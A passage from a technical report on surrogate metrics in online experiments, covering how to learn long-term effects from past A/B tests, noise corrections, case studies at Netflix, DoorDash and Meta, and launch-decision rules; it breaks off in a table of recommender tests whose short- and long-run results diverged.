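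Passing such a check is weak reassurance. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* tested a related diagnostic, which compares the index with an estimate corrected by the late outcomes that have already come in. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by about 25% and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time, but the diagnostic detected a problem in only 11% of runs. It did detect the failure in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. In simulations, the diagnostic caught smaller violations as the number of users grew. But the index's intervals also narrowed, so smaller violations were enough to make them unreliable, and the diagnostic still usually missed some of these harmful violations.

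## Learning the link from past experiments

The slope across users was wrong because users differed in free time. A company that has run many A/B tests has better evidence, because each test changed the early measure through random assignment. Comparing the tests' results shows what happens to the long-term outcome when the company itself changes the early measure.

In the free-time model, each unit of early use lowers the long-term outcome by 0.1, even though users with one more unit have outcomes 0.2 higher on average. Suppose the company has three past tests that ran long enough to measure effects on both early use and the long-term outcome, and were large enough that chance hardly matters.

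| Past change | Effect on early use | Effect on long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | +0.5 | −0.05 |
| A shorter feed | −0.3 | +0.03 |
| A new home page | +0.2 | −0.02 |

Random assignment gives the two groups in each test the same average free time, so free time cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's. The three points lie on a line with a slope of −0.1, which is the true effect. For a new change that raises early use by 0.5, the line gives a forecast of −0.05, whereas the index fitted across users gave +0.10.

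Economists would call assignment to a past test an instrument, because it changes the surrogate at random and affects the outcome only through that change. Unlike an ordinary surrogate index, the method requires a record of which version each past user received. But it lets the company drop the assumption that no hidden cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

Estimating the slopes for an index with several surrogates requires at least as many tests as surrogates. Suppose one test raised visits by 0.4 and solved tasks by 0.1, and lowered the outcome by 0.01. Slopes of −0.1 per visit and 0.3 per task fit this result, but so do slopes of zero and −0.1. If a second test raised visits by 0.2, solved tasks by 0.3 and the outcome by 0.07, only the first pair fits both tests. A second test that moved the two measures in the same proportions as the first could not have distinguished between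 the pairs.

### What the past tests must be like

Learning the link requires past tests with long-run measurements, and most tests don't have them. A company typically launches the winner to everybody after two weeks, which leaves no control group for comparison. Sigerson and colleagues add that the tests that do run long are a selected group. Teams usually end a test early when its effect is very large, good or bad, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. The resulting collection contains few clearly harmful changes, so an analyst who uses it has to assume that the link is the same for harm as for benefit.

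The past tests also need to resemble the new one. Workshop participants warned that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking change. In the free-time model, suppose notifications also irritate people, which lowers the outcome by a further 0.05 for every unit of early use the notifications add. The slope across notification tests is then −0.15, which is right for the next notification test but overstates the harm of a ranking change that raises early use without irritating anyone.

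Irritation is an effect that bypasses the surrogate. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that such effects barely change the slope if they are unrelated, across tests, to the effects on the surrogates. This condition comes from genetics. If some changes please people and others annoy them, regardless of how much each one moved early use, the points scatter around the line but its slope is still −0.1. The forecast for a new change then covers only the part of the effect that passes through the surrogate. A change that lowers the long-term outcome by 0.05 through early use and raises it by 0.08 in some other way is beneficial, but its forecast would be −0.05.

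An extra early measure can sometimes capture the part of a long-term effect that the others miss. Bibaut and colleagues (2023) let some measures act as signs of that part. For example, the share of people who mute notifications could be a sign of irritation. The analyst doesn't have to say which measures carry the effect and which are only signs, but the signs must be rich enough to reflect everything that bypasses the other measures.

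### Why small effects give the wrong slope

The errors in a test's estimated effects on early use and on the long-term outcome are correlated because both estimates come from the same users. Suppose a change truly raises early use by 0.02 and lowers the outcome by 0.002. By chance, the treatment group contains slightly heavier users, which adds 0.03 to its early use. Across users, each extra unit of early use goes with an outcome 0.2 higher, so this imbalance also adds 0.006 to the outcome on average. The estimated effects are then +0.05 and +0.004, and the change looks beneficial.

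If V is the variance of the true effects on early use across tests, and N is the variance that chance adds to the estimates, a regression of estimated outcome effects on estimated early effects gives

naive slope = (−0.1 × V + 0.2 × N) / (V + N)

When the two variances are equal, the slope is (−0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = +0.05, which has the wrong sign. The regression across tests is biased towards the confounded slope it was meant to replace.

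Running more tests of the same size doesn't help, because the ratio of V to N depends on the number of users in each test. With ten thousand such tests, the analyst would only be more confident in +0.05. Peysakhovich and Eckles showed this for two-stage least squares, the standard instrument method, in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (2017). When past tests are the instruments, that method amounts to regressing the groups' average outcomes on their average early measures.

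An analyst can see the noise by randomly reshuffling who counts as treated in each past test. The reshuffled tests have no true effects, but Sigerson and colleagues note that strong relationships between metrics still appear across them. In the free-time model, the slope across reshuffled tests would be +0.2.

The problem is large even at Netflix's scale. Bibaut and colleagues plotted treatment effects on a long-term metric against those on a short-term metric for 96 treatment-control comparisons. When they cut each test down to one million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million.

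### Splitting each test in half

A simple repair is to divide each test's users at random into two halves and estimate the effects separately in each. Both halves have the same true effect, but their luck is independent. If π is a test's true effect on early use, the estimates are

S₁ = π + e₁, S₂ = π + e₂, Y₁ = −0.1π + f₁

where e₁ and f₁ are errors from the first half and e₂ is the error from the second. Within a half, e₁ and f₁ are related, which caused the trouble. Between halves the errors are unrelated, so over many tests

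Cov(Y₁, S₂) / Cov(S₁, S₂) = −0.1V / V = −0.1

The split-half method removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate precise. Suppose the true effects on early use have a standard deviation of 0.02. The table shows the naive slope for tests of different sizes, and the standard error of the split-half slope from 100 tests when the analyst also swaps the halves and averages the two results.

| Users per group | Naive slope | Split-half slope, on average | Standard error with 100 tests |
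|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.173 | −0.1 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | +0.050 | −0.1 | 0.085 |
| 100,000 | −0.073 | −0.1 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.097 | −0.1 | 0.004 |

With 10,000 users per group, a hundred tests typically give a 95% interval from −0.27 to +0.07, which is too wide to show whether early use helps or harms. Ten times as many tests would cut the standard error to 0.027, while ten times as many users in each test would cut it to 0.015. Larger tests are therefore the better option here, although a platform with too little traffic may not be able to run them.

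The jackknife is the extreme case of splitting. It pairs each user's outcome with the average early measure of everyone else in the same group, so no user's random variation affects both sides of a pair. Bibaut and colleagues use an intermediate version that splits users into a few subsets, or folds. It needs only the averages for each fold, which a company can easily log for every test it runs.

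### Subtracting the noise

A company can also estimate the noise and subtract it. The covariance of the errors depends on how the two metrics vary together across users, which a platform can measure very precisely from its whole user base. In the free-time model, the analyst subtracts 0.2N from the observed covariance and N from the observed variance, which leaves a ratio of −0.1V / V = −0.1.

The Netflix researchers compared this subtraction with a method from econometrics, limited information maximum likelihood (LIML). LIML assumes that the true effects lie exactly on a line and that all scatter around it is noise. Effects that bypass early use violate that assumption. The last column below gives the slope in the free-time model when these effects are typically three times as large as the effects through early use, and unrelated to them.

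| Method | Data needed | Assumption about the noise | Slope with bypassing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | Every user's record in every test | None | −0.1 |
| Subtraction | Estimated effects from each test, plus the noise covariance | The same in all tests | −0.1 |
| LIML | Estimated effects from each test, plus the noise covariance | The same pattern in all tests | −0.29 |

In the researchers' simulations, the naive regression was heavily biased and both corrections were much more accurate. When no effects bypassed the early measures, LIML had a considerably smaller standard error than subtraction in small tests. When some did, LIML could be extremely biased, while subtraction still converged to the right slope. Subtraction is the safer default because a company can rarely be sure that no effects bypass its early measures.

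On the 96 Netflix comparisons, subtraction cut the median bias in the covariance by about 63%. The researchers had no independent true value to compare with, so they measured bias against the same correction applied to the full-size tests. The reduction therefore shows that subtraction gives similar answers at different test sizes, but it is weaker evidence that those answers are right. Netflix uses the method to develop its proxy metrics, partly because its many independent teams invent their own metrics and need a quick way to see how each one relates to the same long-term goal.

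The slope of −0.1 describes the effect of early use, but a forecast for a small new test must also account for noise in the measured effect. If true effects and noise have equal variances, half of the measured effect is noise on average, so the best forecast is −0.05 per measured unit. Chou's blending weights correct for the same noise, and the correction is stronger when the company demands stronger evidence before launching.

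### Keeping only the strongest tests

Peysakhovich and Eckles proposed regularization, or restricting a model so that it doesn't fit noise. One form drops the tests with small effects and fits the slope to the rest. Sigerson and colleagues explain that this works if a few tests have far larger effects than the others. In the free-time model, tests with true effects ten times the usual size would give a slope of −0.097, even with only 10,000 users per group. But if true effects follow a bell curve, the tests with the largest measured effects are also the ones where chance contributed most, and the slope among them is still +0.05. A slope fitted to a few extreme tests may also be inaccurate for ordinary ones if the true link is curved.

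Meta combines the two ideas. Day and colleagues describe the work in a 2026 case study on learning "robust, long-run surrogate metrics", and Sigerson and colleagues summarize it as using past experiments as instruments to build a regularized model that predicts long-run changes in new tests. Regularization also helps when a company has more early measures than long tests. An ordinary regression then has no single answer, but adding a penalty on large coefficients gives one. Because that answer depends partly on the penalty, it is particularly important to check the model on tests that weren't used to fit it.

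### Curved links and people who respond differently

The methods so far assume that each extra unit of a surrogate adds the same amount to the predicted long-term outcome. In a later paper, Bibaut and colleagues replace this linear relationship with a flexible function h. They look for an h whose average over the users in each past test group equals that group's average long-term outcome. They again split the groups so that no user's random variation is counted twice. The resulting index stays valid when a hidden cause affects both the early measures and the outcome.

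Each past group gives one equation for the curve linking early behaviour to the long-term outcome, so even with a hundred groups, many curves fit. The forecast is reliable only if the early behaviour produced by the new change resembles some mixture of the behaviour produced by past changes. The researchers therefore add a correction that reweights past groups to resemble the new one. In simulations with a single early measure, the correction substantially reduced the median squared error. But when the past groups could match the new one only approximately, which is the realistic case, the estimated correction didn't appear to converge as the number of tests grew.

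The method also assumes that the surrogate's effect on the outcome doesn't depend on the hidden cause, so an extra visit has the same effect on busy people as on people with free time. The earlier streaming example breaks this assumption, because extra viewing made no difference to loyal subscribers, while each hour changed the renewal rate of the wavering tenth by eight points. Past tests that raised everybody's viewing equally would show the overall renewal rate rising by 0.8 points per hour, with no confounding. The new ranking raised average viewing by 0.85 hours, so the forecast would be a gain of 0.68 points. The renewal rate actually fell by 0.4 points, because the extra hours went to loyal subscribers and wavering ones watched less.

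Using past tests can remove confounding but still lead to wrong predictions when a new change affects different people than the earlier changes did. The company can reduce this risk by using separate surrogates for groups it can identify in advance, such as viewing among members whose use was already falling.

### Estimating a slope and ranking metrics

Removing shared noise gives a better estimate of the slope, but it can make a company worse at choosing among metrics. Provenzano gives an example with two candidate metrics, A and B, whose true effects have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the true effects on the outcome metric. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise restores the correct values on average, but it also shrinks the gap between the candidates from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing the uncertainty from having a limited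 number of tests. The corrected ranking would therefore need 16 times as many tests to be as reliable as the uncorrected one.

This happens when metrics that correlate with the outcome across customers also tend to move with it across tests. To check this, Provenzano split the customers in 262 Zalando tests into halves and measured how well 69 candidate metrics agreed with the outcome metric across the halves. Ranking the metrics by this agreement gave a similar order to ranking them by shared noise (rank correlation 0.65).

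In simulations based on the same archive, the uncorrected method put two candidates in the right order 82% of the time. Subtracting the shared noise reduced this to 73%, while correcting only for the noise in the candidate metric raised it to 85%. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulated data, the uncorrected method dropped to 60% and did worse than all but one of the corrections. Results on tests held back from the ranking followed the simulated pattern, although no single difference was statistically significant.

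In the free-time model, the customer-level link and the effect of a change have opposite signs, so an uncorrected ranking would favour early use, which does harm. Clickbait carries the same risk, as in the earlier advertising example. A company should run the split-half comparison on its own tests before deciding whether to skip the noise correction. Forecasting how much a change will help or harm requires the correction either way.

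### Predicting the late effect from similar tests

Tripuraneni and colleagues treat a company's tests as draws from one population and rely on regular patterns in that population instead of causal assumptions about the surrogate. Their forecast is sound if the next test comes from the same population, whether or not the treatment affects the long-term outcome through the surrogate.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* applies a similar idea to tests at DoorDash. To forecast a new test's effect on day 55, the method finds the past tests whose daily effects over the first 20 days followed the most similar path. It then regresses the day-55 effects of those tests on their early effects and applies the fitted regression to the new test. The company chooses how many tests to match by leaving out one past test at a time and predicting it from the others.

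The method needs only daily averages for each group, so it runs in seconds or minutes, while an analysis of user records can take hours or days. In the DoorDash data, it predicted late effects better than versions of the surrogate index that used the same averages. Because it works with effects directly, it can account for changes that stay in place and keep affecting people after the first weeks, as long as similar past changes did the same. In small tests, shared noise could also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because a treatment group that happens to contain heavier users will probably look better on both day 20 and day 55.

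### Using other measures to adjust for the hidden cause

A company without long tests can try to adjust for the hidden cause in its historical data, but a few noisy controls are not enough, as the example of last month's use showed.

Hung and Chen's proximal surrogate index uses two noisy measures of the hidden cause, each in a different role. In a linear model, it works in two steps.

1. In the historical data, predict the first measure from early use and the second measure.
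2. Regress the long-term outcome on early use and on that prediction.

The noise in the first measure is unrelated to both early use and the second measure, so step 1 gives the same prediction it would if the company could observe free time directly. Step 2 then correctly separates the influence of early use from that of free time, and the coefficient on early use is −0.1. The general version of the method doesn't require the relationships to be linear.

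The first measure must reflect the hidden cause without affecting, or being affected by, the change, the surrogates or the second measure. It must also be available for the new experiment's users and relate to the hidden cause in the same way as in the historical data. The second measure must have no link to the outcome beyond what the surrogates and the hidden cause explain, and only the historical data need to contain it. For a job-training program, Hung and Chen suggest test scores from before the training as the first measure and a later survey of people's confidence in searching for work as the second. For an AI assistant, where the hidden cause may be users' skill, the first could be a short quiz at sign-up and the second the clarity of people's early requests.

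Last month's use would be a weak first measure for free time, because the same passing enthusiasm could raise both last month's use and this week's. A company can't confirm these conditions from the data, and the method still fails if the change affects the outcome directly. It is also less precise. This was the method that came close to the true gain in the Job Corps data, but its standard error was more than twice that of the ordinary index.

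### With few or no long tests

A company can sometimes measure long-run outcomes without running a longer experiment. If it tests a change for two weeks and rejects it, both groups go back to the old version, and the company can compare their outcomes six months later. The difference measures the lasting effect of a two-week exposure. The company learns less from this than it would from the effect of a permanent change, but the comparison is still randomized.

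If there are no long tests, the remaining choices are an autosurrogate, a proximal index if suitable measures exist, or an index fitted across users. For the last, Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so spreads them over many related measures. This averages out the noise in the measures but doesn't correct for a hidden cause. In the free-time model, a hundred noisy readings of early use would bring the slope closer to the confounded value of +0.2.

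A company with one or two long tests can treat the whole index as a single surrogate and estimate one conversion factor, because it has too few tests to fit a separate weight to each of a dozen measures. In the free-time model, the forecast from the index fitted across users was +0.10 for a change whose true effect was −0.05, so the conversion factor is −0.05/0.10 = −0.5. If the next change raises early use by 0.3, the index gives a forecast of +0.06, and multiplying by the factor gives −0.03, which is the true effect in the model.

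When an index combines several measures, the factor corrects its scale but not their relative weights. For example, the earlier index valued a visit at 0.4 and a solved task at 0.1, when each was truly worth 0.1. A long test of a change that raised only visits would give a factor of one quarter. Applying that factor to a change that adds 0.6 solved tasks would turn a correct forecast of 0.06 into 0.015. The long test should therefore use a change that moves the early measures in roughly the same proportions as the changes the company expects to make next.

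## Testing a surrogate against long experiments and deciding from it

A company can't check a conversion factor against the long test it was fitted to, because the fitting makes the forecast for that test correct. It has to leave some long tests out of the fitting and, for each one, compare the effect the surrogate would have forecast after two weeks with the effect the test later measured.

### Accurate estimates and matching decisions

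A company can require a surrogate's forecasts to be close to the late effects, or only to lead to the same launch decisions. A surrogate can meet either standard and fail the other. In the earlier example of free time, a forecast four times too large still led to the right launch decision. A forecast of −0.01 for a change whose late effect is +0.01 is off by only 0.02, but it leads the company to reject a change that helps.

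Platform staff mostly judge surrogates by the decisions they lead to. Sigerson and colleagues note that matching the long-term result in sign or statistical significance may be easier to achieve than a small average error. Counting correct decisions also weights every mistake equally, although rejecting a change that would gain 0.01 does far less harm than launching one that loses 0.20.

To score the decisions, an analyst treats the long test's result as correct and assumes that the company launches any change with a statistically significant gain.

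- **Precision** is the share of the surrogate's launches that the long test would also have launched.
- **Recall** is the share of the long test's launches that the surrogate would have found.
- **F1** combines them. It is twice the number of correct calls, divided by the number of calls the surrogate made plus the number it should have made.
- **A wrong-direction call** is a significant forecast of a gain where the long test found a significant loss, or the reverse.

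Analysts can count significant losses as calls too. In either case, a surrogate whose interval includes zero makes no call.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* compares two sets of launch decisions for 1,098 test arms (versions on trial) of Netflix's personalization algorithms, one based on an autosurrogate with 14 days of data and the other on direct measurement over 63 days. The decisions matched about 95% of the time. The autosurrogate had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%, and none of the arms that would have been launched based on it had a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

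The 95% is less impressive than it looks because most arms weren't worth launching by either measure. The published rates are consistent with each other if about one arm in ten was a winner at 63 days. That gives roughly these counts per 1,000 arms.

| | 63 days: launch | 63 days: don't launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days: launch | 65 | 17 | 82 |
| 14 days: don't launch | 35 | 883 | 918 |
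| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The decisions match for 948 arms. A rule that never launched anything would match for 900 and have a recall of zero.

The 95% also makes sense only as a measure of agreement on whether to launch, not on whether each arm helped, harmed or had no detectable effect. About 79% of the 63-day readings showed no significant effect, compared with 86.5% of the autosurrogate's. Because of that 7.5-point gap, the two can have agreed on this three-way verdict for at most 92.5% of the arms.

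The absence of harmful launches is better evidence. The counts imply roughly 90 launches among the 1,098 arms, and none had a significantly negative effect at 63 days. If the launches were independent, that result would be unlikely with a true rate of such mistakes above about 3%. Arms in the same test share a control group, so the actual upper limit is somewhat higher. A small harm could also go undetected at 63 days.

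The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the two readings share noise that makes the autosurrogate look more accurate than it is. But noise in the 63-day reading also makes it look less accurate, because some of the 35 winners it missed were probably lucky results rather than real gains. The average difference between the readings was close to zero, but large differences were more common than in a normal distribution.

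Two-week tests miss 35% of the winners that two-month tests find, but a company can run more of them. If 100 two-month tests find ten winners, 100 two-week tests find 6.5, so the company needs 100 / 0.65 = 154 two-week tests to find ten. The researchers give the increase as about 53%. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks could raise a platform's capacity by up to 300%, so they conclude that the added capacity probably outweighs the missed winners.

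They assume that the extra tests are as promising as the existing ones, that gains from different changes add up, and that an extra test costs almost nothing. The extra tests could be much less promising and still make up the difference. If the company used all 300 extra slots, it would find the missing 3.5 winners even with less than a fifth of the usual success rate. The assumption about cost is weaker. If engineers' time limits the number of tests, the company has to build 154 changes to get the gains of 100, and a developer whose candidates are newly trained models pays much more for each one than a team adjusting a ranking formula.

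The calculation also leaves out the 17 unconfirmed launches in every 82 and counts every winner as equally valuable. Large gains are easier to detect in two weeks, so the missed winners are probably smaller than average and the real loss is probably less than 35%. The calculation also treats the 63-day result as final, but neither the long tests nor the short ones would detect a harm that first appears in month six.

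### What a launch rule would have earned

To account for the size of each mistake, a company can add up the effects on its main outcome metric of everything a decision rule would have launched. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) call this total the rule's cumulative return in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*.

Calculating the return from the measured outcomes of the launched changes overstates it, because which changes are launched depends partly on chance. Suppose a company's past changes had no effect, and its rule is to launch whenever early use rises. Early use rises by chance in half of the tests, and the noise it shares with the long-term outcome tends to raise the measured outcome too. If the standard error of the measured effect on early use is 0.02, and users with one more unit of early use have an outcome 0.2 higher on average, the launched changes appear to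 raise the outcome by about 0.003 each. This bias, called the winner's curse, favours proxies that share a lot of noise with the outcome.

Chou and colleagues avoid the bias by dividing the users in each test into, say, ten groups. They apply the rule to nine groups, measure the winner's effect in the tenth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. The result slightly understates the rule's performance because each winner is chosen using only nine-tenths of the data.

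A study of 123 past Netflix tests compared the existing rule, which launched the arm with the largest significant gain in an old proxy metric, with two rules that used a new proxy. The simple calculation ranked one new rule far above the other, but the corrected one put them about level. The best estimate was that a new rule would have raised cumulative returns by about 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. The evidence for adoption was therefore moderate, but switching took little effort, and Netflix adopted the new rule. The method corrects for luck but misses effects that arrive after the tests end, because it counts the outcome only for as long as they ran.

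*PROXIMA* (2026) also scores a proxy by how often it gives the right launch decision. Its guidelines favour a proxy that gets the direction right at least 95% of the time, even if its correlation with the outcome is only moderate. They recommend repeating the check as users and products change, and adding guardrails (metrics that can block a launch if they fall) for groups of users where the proxy has been unreliable.

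### An evaluator for a conversational assistant

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate that Meta has tested and can compute before any user sees a new version.

1. The candidate assistant answers 4,832 fixed prompts taken from past conversations.
2. A classifier scores each answer. Its training data were logged conversations, and it learned to predict whether the user would start another session within six hours.
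3. A formula turns the difference in average score between the candidate and the current assistant into a forecast of the change in engagement. It has four inputs, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability.

The researchers compared forecasts with A/B tests for 489 contrasts, each between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments. The fairest check uses the 113 contrasts from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula and tried it on an earlier batch. Seven-day engagement changed significantly in 68 of those contrasts. Here, a "call" means a significant forecast in either direction.

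| | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 33.3% | 35.3% | 34.3% |
| Full formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 77.3% | 85.3% | 81.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from comparisons between capability tiers. On those 35 comparisons, F1 was 97.1% for the formula and 3.0% for the classifier score, and all 31 of the score's wrong-direction predictions were among them. In the earlier batch, the score had predicted gains for 22 candidates from a different tier, and engagement fell for all 22. The formula corrected these errors because it included the tier.

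On the 78 contrasts within a tier, F1 was 66.7% for the formula and 63.0% for the score, and the true difference could easily be zero. Meta uses the tool to choose which training checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) to test in an experiment and which system prompts to promote. These candidates mostly come from the same tier, so 67% is a better guide than 81% to how well the tool works for these choices.

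The 113 contrasts are not independent tests, since some share a control group and 36 come from one experiment. When each experiment counts equally, F1 is 63.0% for the formula and 16.0% for the score. Li and colleagues made every forecast before its experiment ran, but they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the results.

Their data also show that abstaining can prevent errors. On 286 earlier contrasts, the classifier score made eight wrong-direction calls when it could abstain and 18 when it had to call every contrast. The most confident half of the full formula's calls were all correct. That sample includes data from the tool's development, so the record would probably be worse on new experiments. Still, a team could reasonably act on the confident forecasts and run A/B tests for the rest.

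The study's benchmark is engagement over seven days, which is itself an early measure, so the results show how well one surrogate predicts another and do not validate a long-term outcome. Li and colleagues state that "Engagement is not user welfare". They recommend the tool for deciding which candidates get an experiment, and leave launch decisions to A/B tests and human review. Even for choosing candidates, the tool may miss one that helps a small group of users because it moves average engagement too little.

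### Nine trials that ran for years

The longest-running check comes from development economics, and it uses the stricter standard of an accurate estimate. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) uses nine randomized trials with follow-ups of five to 20 years, including trials of cash transfers in Mexico, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. For each trial, the researchers hid the treated group's late outcomes, built an index from the control group's records, and compared the index's estimate with the real effect. Comparability was close to guaranteed because both datasets came from the same trial, so most of the error should come from failures of surrogacy and the prediction model.

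The index estimates were too low by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, nearly half of the average true effect of 0.105. Bernard and colleagues tried five ways of building the index, from a single surrogate to machine learning, and all had this bias. They suggest that it arose because the early surveys did not measure some of the ways the programs helped people, and because the models pulled their predictions towards the average.

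The surrogate estimates had standard errors 52% as large as those from the real long-term outcomes, a gain in precision equal to nearly quadrupling the number of participants. But the typical total error of the best versions, which combines the average bias with its variation between cases, was about 0.10 standard deviations, as large as the average effect. The GAIN estimate described earlier was more accurate than the usual result in these trials.

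The researchers found that the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and a higher correlation did not go with a smaller bias. A company therefore can't validate an index by showing that it forecasts individual users accurately. Adding pre-treatment data to the index also made the bias slightly worse, from −0.050 to −0.064 in their preferred method. They think leaving this data out exaggerated the link between surrogates and outcomes, which happened to cancel part of the underestimate, but they advise against relying on this cancellation.

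The bias seemed larger when more years separated the surrogates from the outcome and when programs had several components, but neither pattern was statistically clear. Long follow-ups are more common when short-run effects are promising, so the index may do worse on ordinary programs.

Bernard and colleagues suggest reading a surrogate estimate as a lower bound on the benefit, which would be risky for product changes. A development program that helps people through one channel probably helps them through others, so the effects that the index misses tend to be good. Companies, however, select product changes for raising the early measure, and the missed effects may be harms caused by raising it. Even in the development trials, early gains could fade. Most of the effects of cash grants in Uganda that were significant after two and four years had disappeared by the ninth.

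*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of customer discounts, found a closer match between an index's predictions and actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, the index's estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the real effect. Using the index to choose which customers should get the discount did significantly better than the company's existing practice once the index had more than a month of data. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison between targeting with the index and targeting with real 18-month revenue had little statistical power, so it could have missed a sizable difference.

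### Where platform specialists agree and disagree

Participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long test. Learning an index from experiments takes many long tests, but even one or two can reveal that an index is badly wrong, though they can't show that it is reliable. If ten long tests contain no reversal, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as 26%, and lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 tests without a reversal.

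Sigerson and colleagues cite the Netflix result as a reason autosurrogates are hard to beat, since such high consistency limits how much a more elaborate index could add. Consistency can rise only from 95% to 100%, but recall was 65%, which leaves considerable room for a better index to find winners that the autosurrogate missed.

Decision-makers rarely base a launch decision on the forecast alone. They often know how a new change differs from past ones, perhaps from interviews with users, and the participants thought it appropriate to adjust the forecast for that. The adjustment is hard to make if nobody knows which early measure moved the index, which is another reason to prefer an index that people can explain. A company should also record the forecast before and after the adjustment so it can tell whether its staff's judgment helped.

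Most participants thought novelty effects were common, and one platform discards the first few days of test data because of them, but others felt that novelty would seldom change a decision. Participants also disagreed about whether a surrogate learned from one kind of change works for another. Most doubted it, but at least one thought a broad measure could serve for several kinds. Sigerson and colleagues suggest asking which mechanisms a change affects and comparing tests that work through the same ones.

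Data from DoorDash support the narrower view. For each of about 1,000 combinations of test and metric, *Many Hands Make Light Work* takes the 50 past results with the most similar early effects and checks whether the link between early and late effects differs in that group. It differed significantly in about 77% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A single formula for all the company's tests would therefore have fitted many of them badly.

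The choice of which tests to run long can spoil the check too. If a company continues only the tests whose early results look good, it can calculate the surrogate's precision but not its recall, because it never learns which rejected changes would have succeeded. Choosing some tests at random to run long, before anybody sees the early results, avoids this problem.

Short tests also reach active users first and may miss anyone who doesn't open the product during the test. Those missing users may include the people a company most wants to retain, and they could respond quite differently.

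### Choosing whether to launch, extend, hold out or refuse to extrapolate

Before each test, a company can use this evidence to write a plan, which should name the long-term outcome, the early measure, the forecasting formula, the past long tests that support it, and one date for the decision. Checking every day and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false winners.

| Result of the short test | Decision |
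|---|---|
| Similar changes have had long tests, the forecast is clearly positive after allowing for past errors, and no guardrail has fallen | Launch |
| The forecast could be positive or negative, or the effect is still changing from week to week | Extend the test |
| The forecast is good, but the change will stay in place for a long time, is hard to undo, or has few similar long tests behind it | Launch, but hold out a group |
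| No similar change has had a long test, the early effect is outside the range of past effects, or the change acts directly on the early measure | Refuse to extrapolate |

**Allowing for past errors.** The standard error of an index leaves out the error from failed assumptions, but past long tests show how large that error has been. Suppose an index forecasts a gain of 0.50 points in six-month retention with a standard error of 0.10, for an interval of 0.30 to 0.70. In 20 past long tests that the company did not use to fit the index, the forecast errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The combined error is √(0.10² + 0.30²) = 0.32, and the interval becomes −0.12 to 1.12. This is a little too wide, because noise in the long tests accounts for part of the forecast errors, but it is much more realistic. If the forecasts had been 0.20 too high on average, the company should also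 subtract 0.20 from the new forecast, provided that the new change resembles the old ones.

Launching can be reasonable even when the interval includes zero. In the example, the best guess is still a gain of 0.50, so launching is reasonable if the change is cheap and easy to undo. Chou and colleagues cite research finding that strictly requiring p < 0.05 generally fails to maximize a company's outcome metrics, though companies that find false discoveries especially harmful may want a stricter requirement. A change that could seriously harm some users deserves a stricter rule, because the average return doesn't show how the harm is distributed.

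**Extending.** Extra weeks are worthwhile if the result could change the decision. If people entered the test gradually, some long-term outcomes will already have arrived. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* gives the example of a streaming service that enrolls users over 12 weeks and measures retention after 90 days. Four months after the start, about a third of users have a result. The company can then apply prediction-powered inference, introduced earlier, which corrects the index with these real results:

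estimate = real effect among the users with results + λ × (index effect among all users − index effect among the users with results)

λ is a number that sets how much weight the index gets, and the analyst chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose that among the users with results the real effect is 1.4 points and the index effect is 2.6, and that among all users the index effect is 2.0. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.4 + (2.0 − 2.6) = 0.8 points. An index used alone would have given 2.0.

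The paper recommends this as the main analysis, with the ordinary index as a secondary check. The method assumes that early entrants resemble later ones, which may not be true if enthusiasts join first or the season changes. It also needs enough results. In a sample of 30,000 users where purchases were rare, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

In a holdout, the company launches the change but keeps a random group of users on the old version. Because everybody else serves as the comparison, this group can be half as large as each group in an equally split test. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 3,100 held-out users, instead of 6,300 in each group. However, the held-out users miss a change that the company believes is good, and engineers have to keep the old version running.

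Holdouts are harder to interpret for AI assistants because the new version keeps changing. If a developer keeps one group on the January model until July while everybody else moves through six new models, the difference between the groups in July measures the effect of the whole sequence. The developer can learn whether the launches together helped or harmed users, but not which model was responsible. To learn about a single change, such as a warmer tone, the developer would have to leave that change out of every later model the holdout group receives.

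A company can refuse to extrapolate from the early effect. It still reports that effect, labeled as early, but doesn't multiply it by a factor learned from other changes. It then runs a long test or decides on other grounds, such as expert review or cost. This approach suits new products, radical redesigns, and kinds of change whose early effects have reversed before. It also suits a chatbot update that adds a follow-up question to every answer if the early measure is the number of messages, because the update raises that number whether or not anyone benefits.

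## Recommender systems in which short-run and long-run results diverged

Platforms have published a handful of tests in which the early result shrank or changed sign over several months. Cunningham et al. and Sigerson et al. collected most of these from company publications, leaked documents and books, so for several tests only the main figures are public.

| Change | Early reading | Late reading |
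|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the notifications it judges relevant | Time spent falls | Higher than in the control group after a year |
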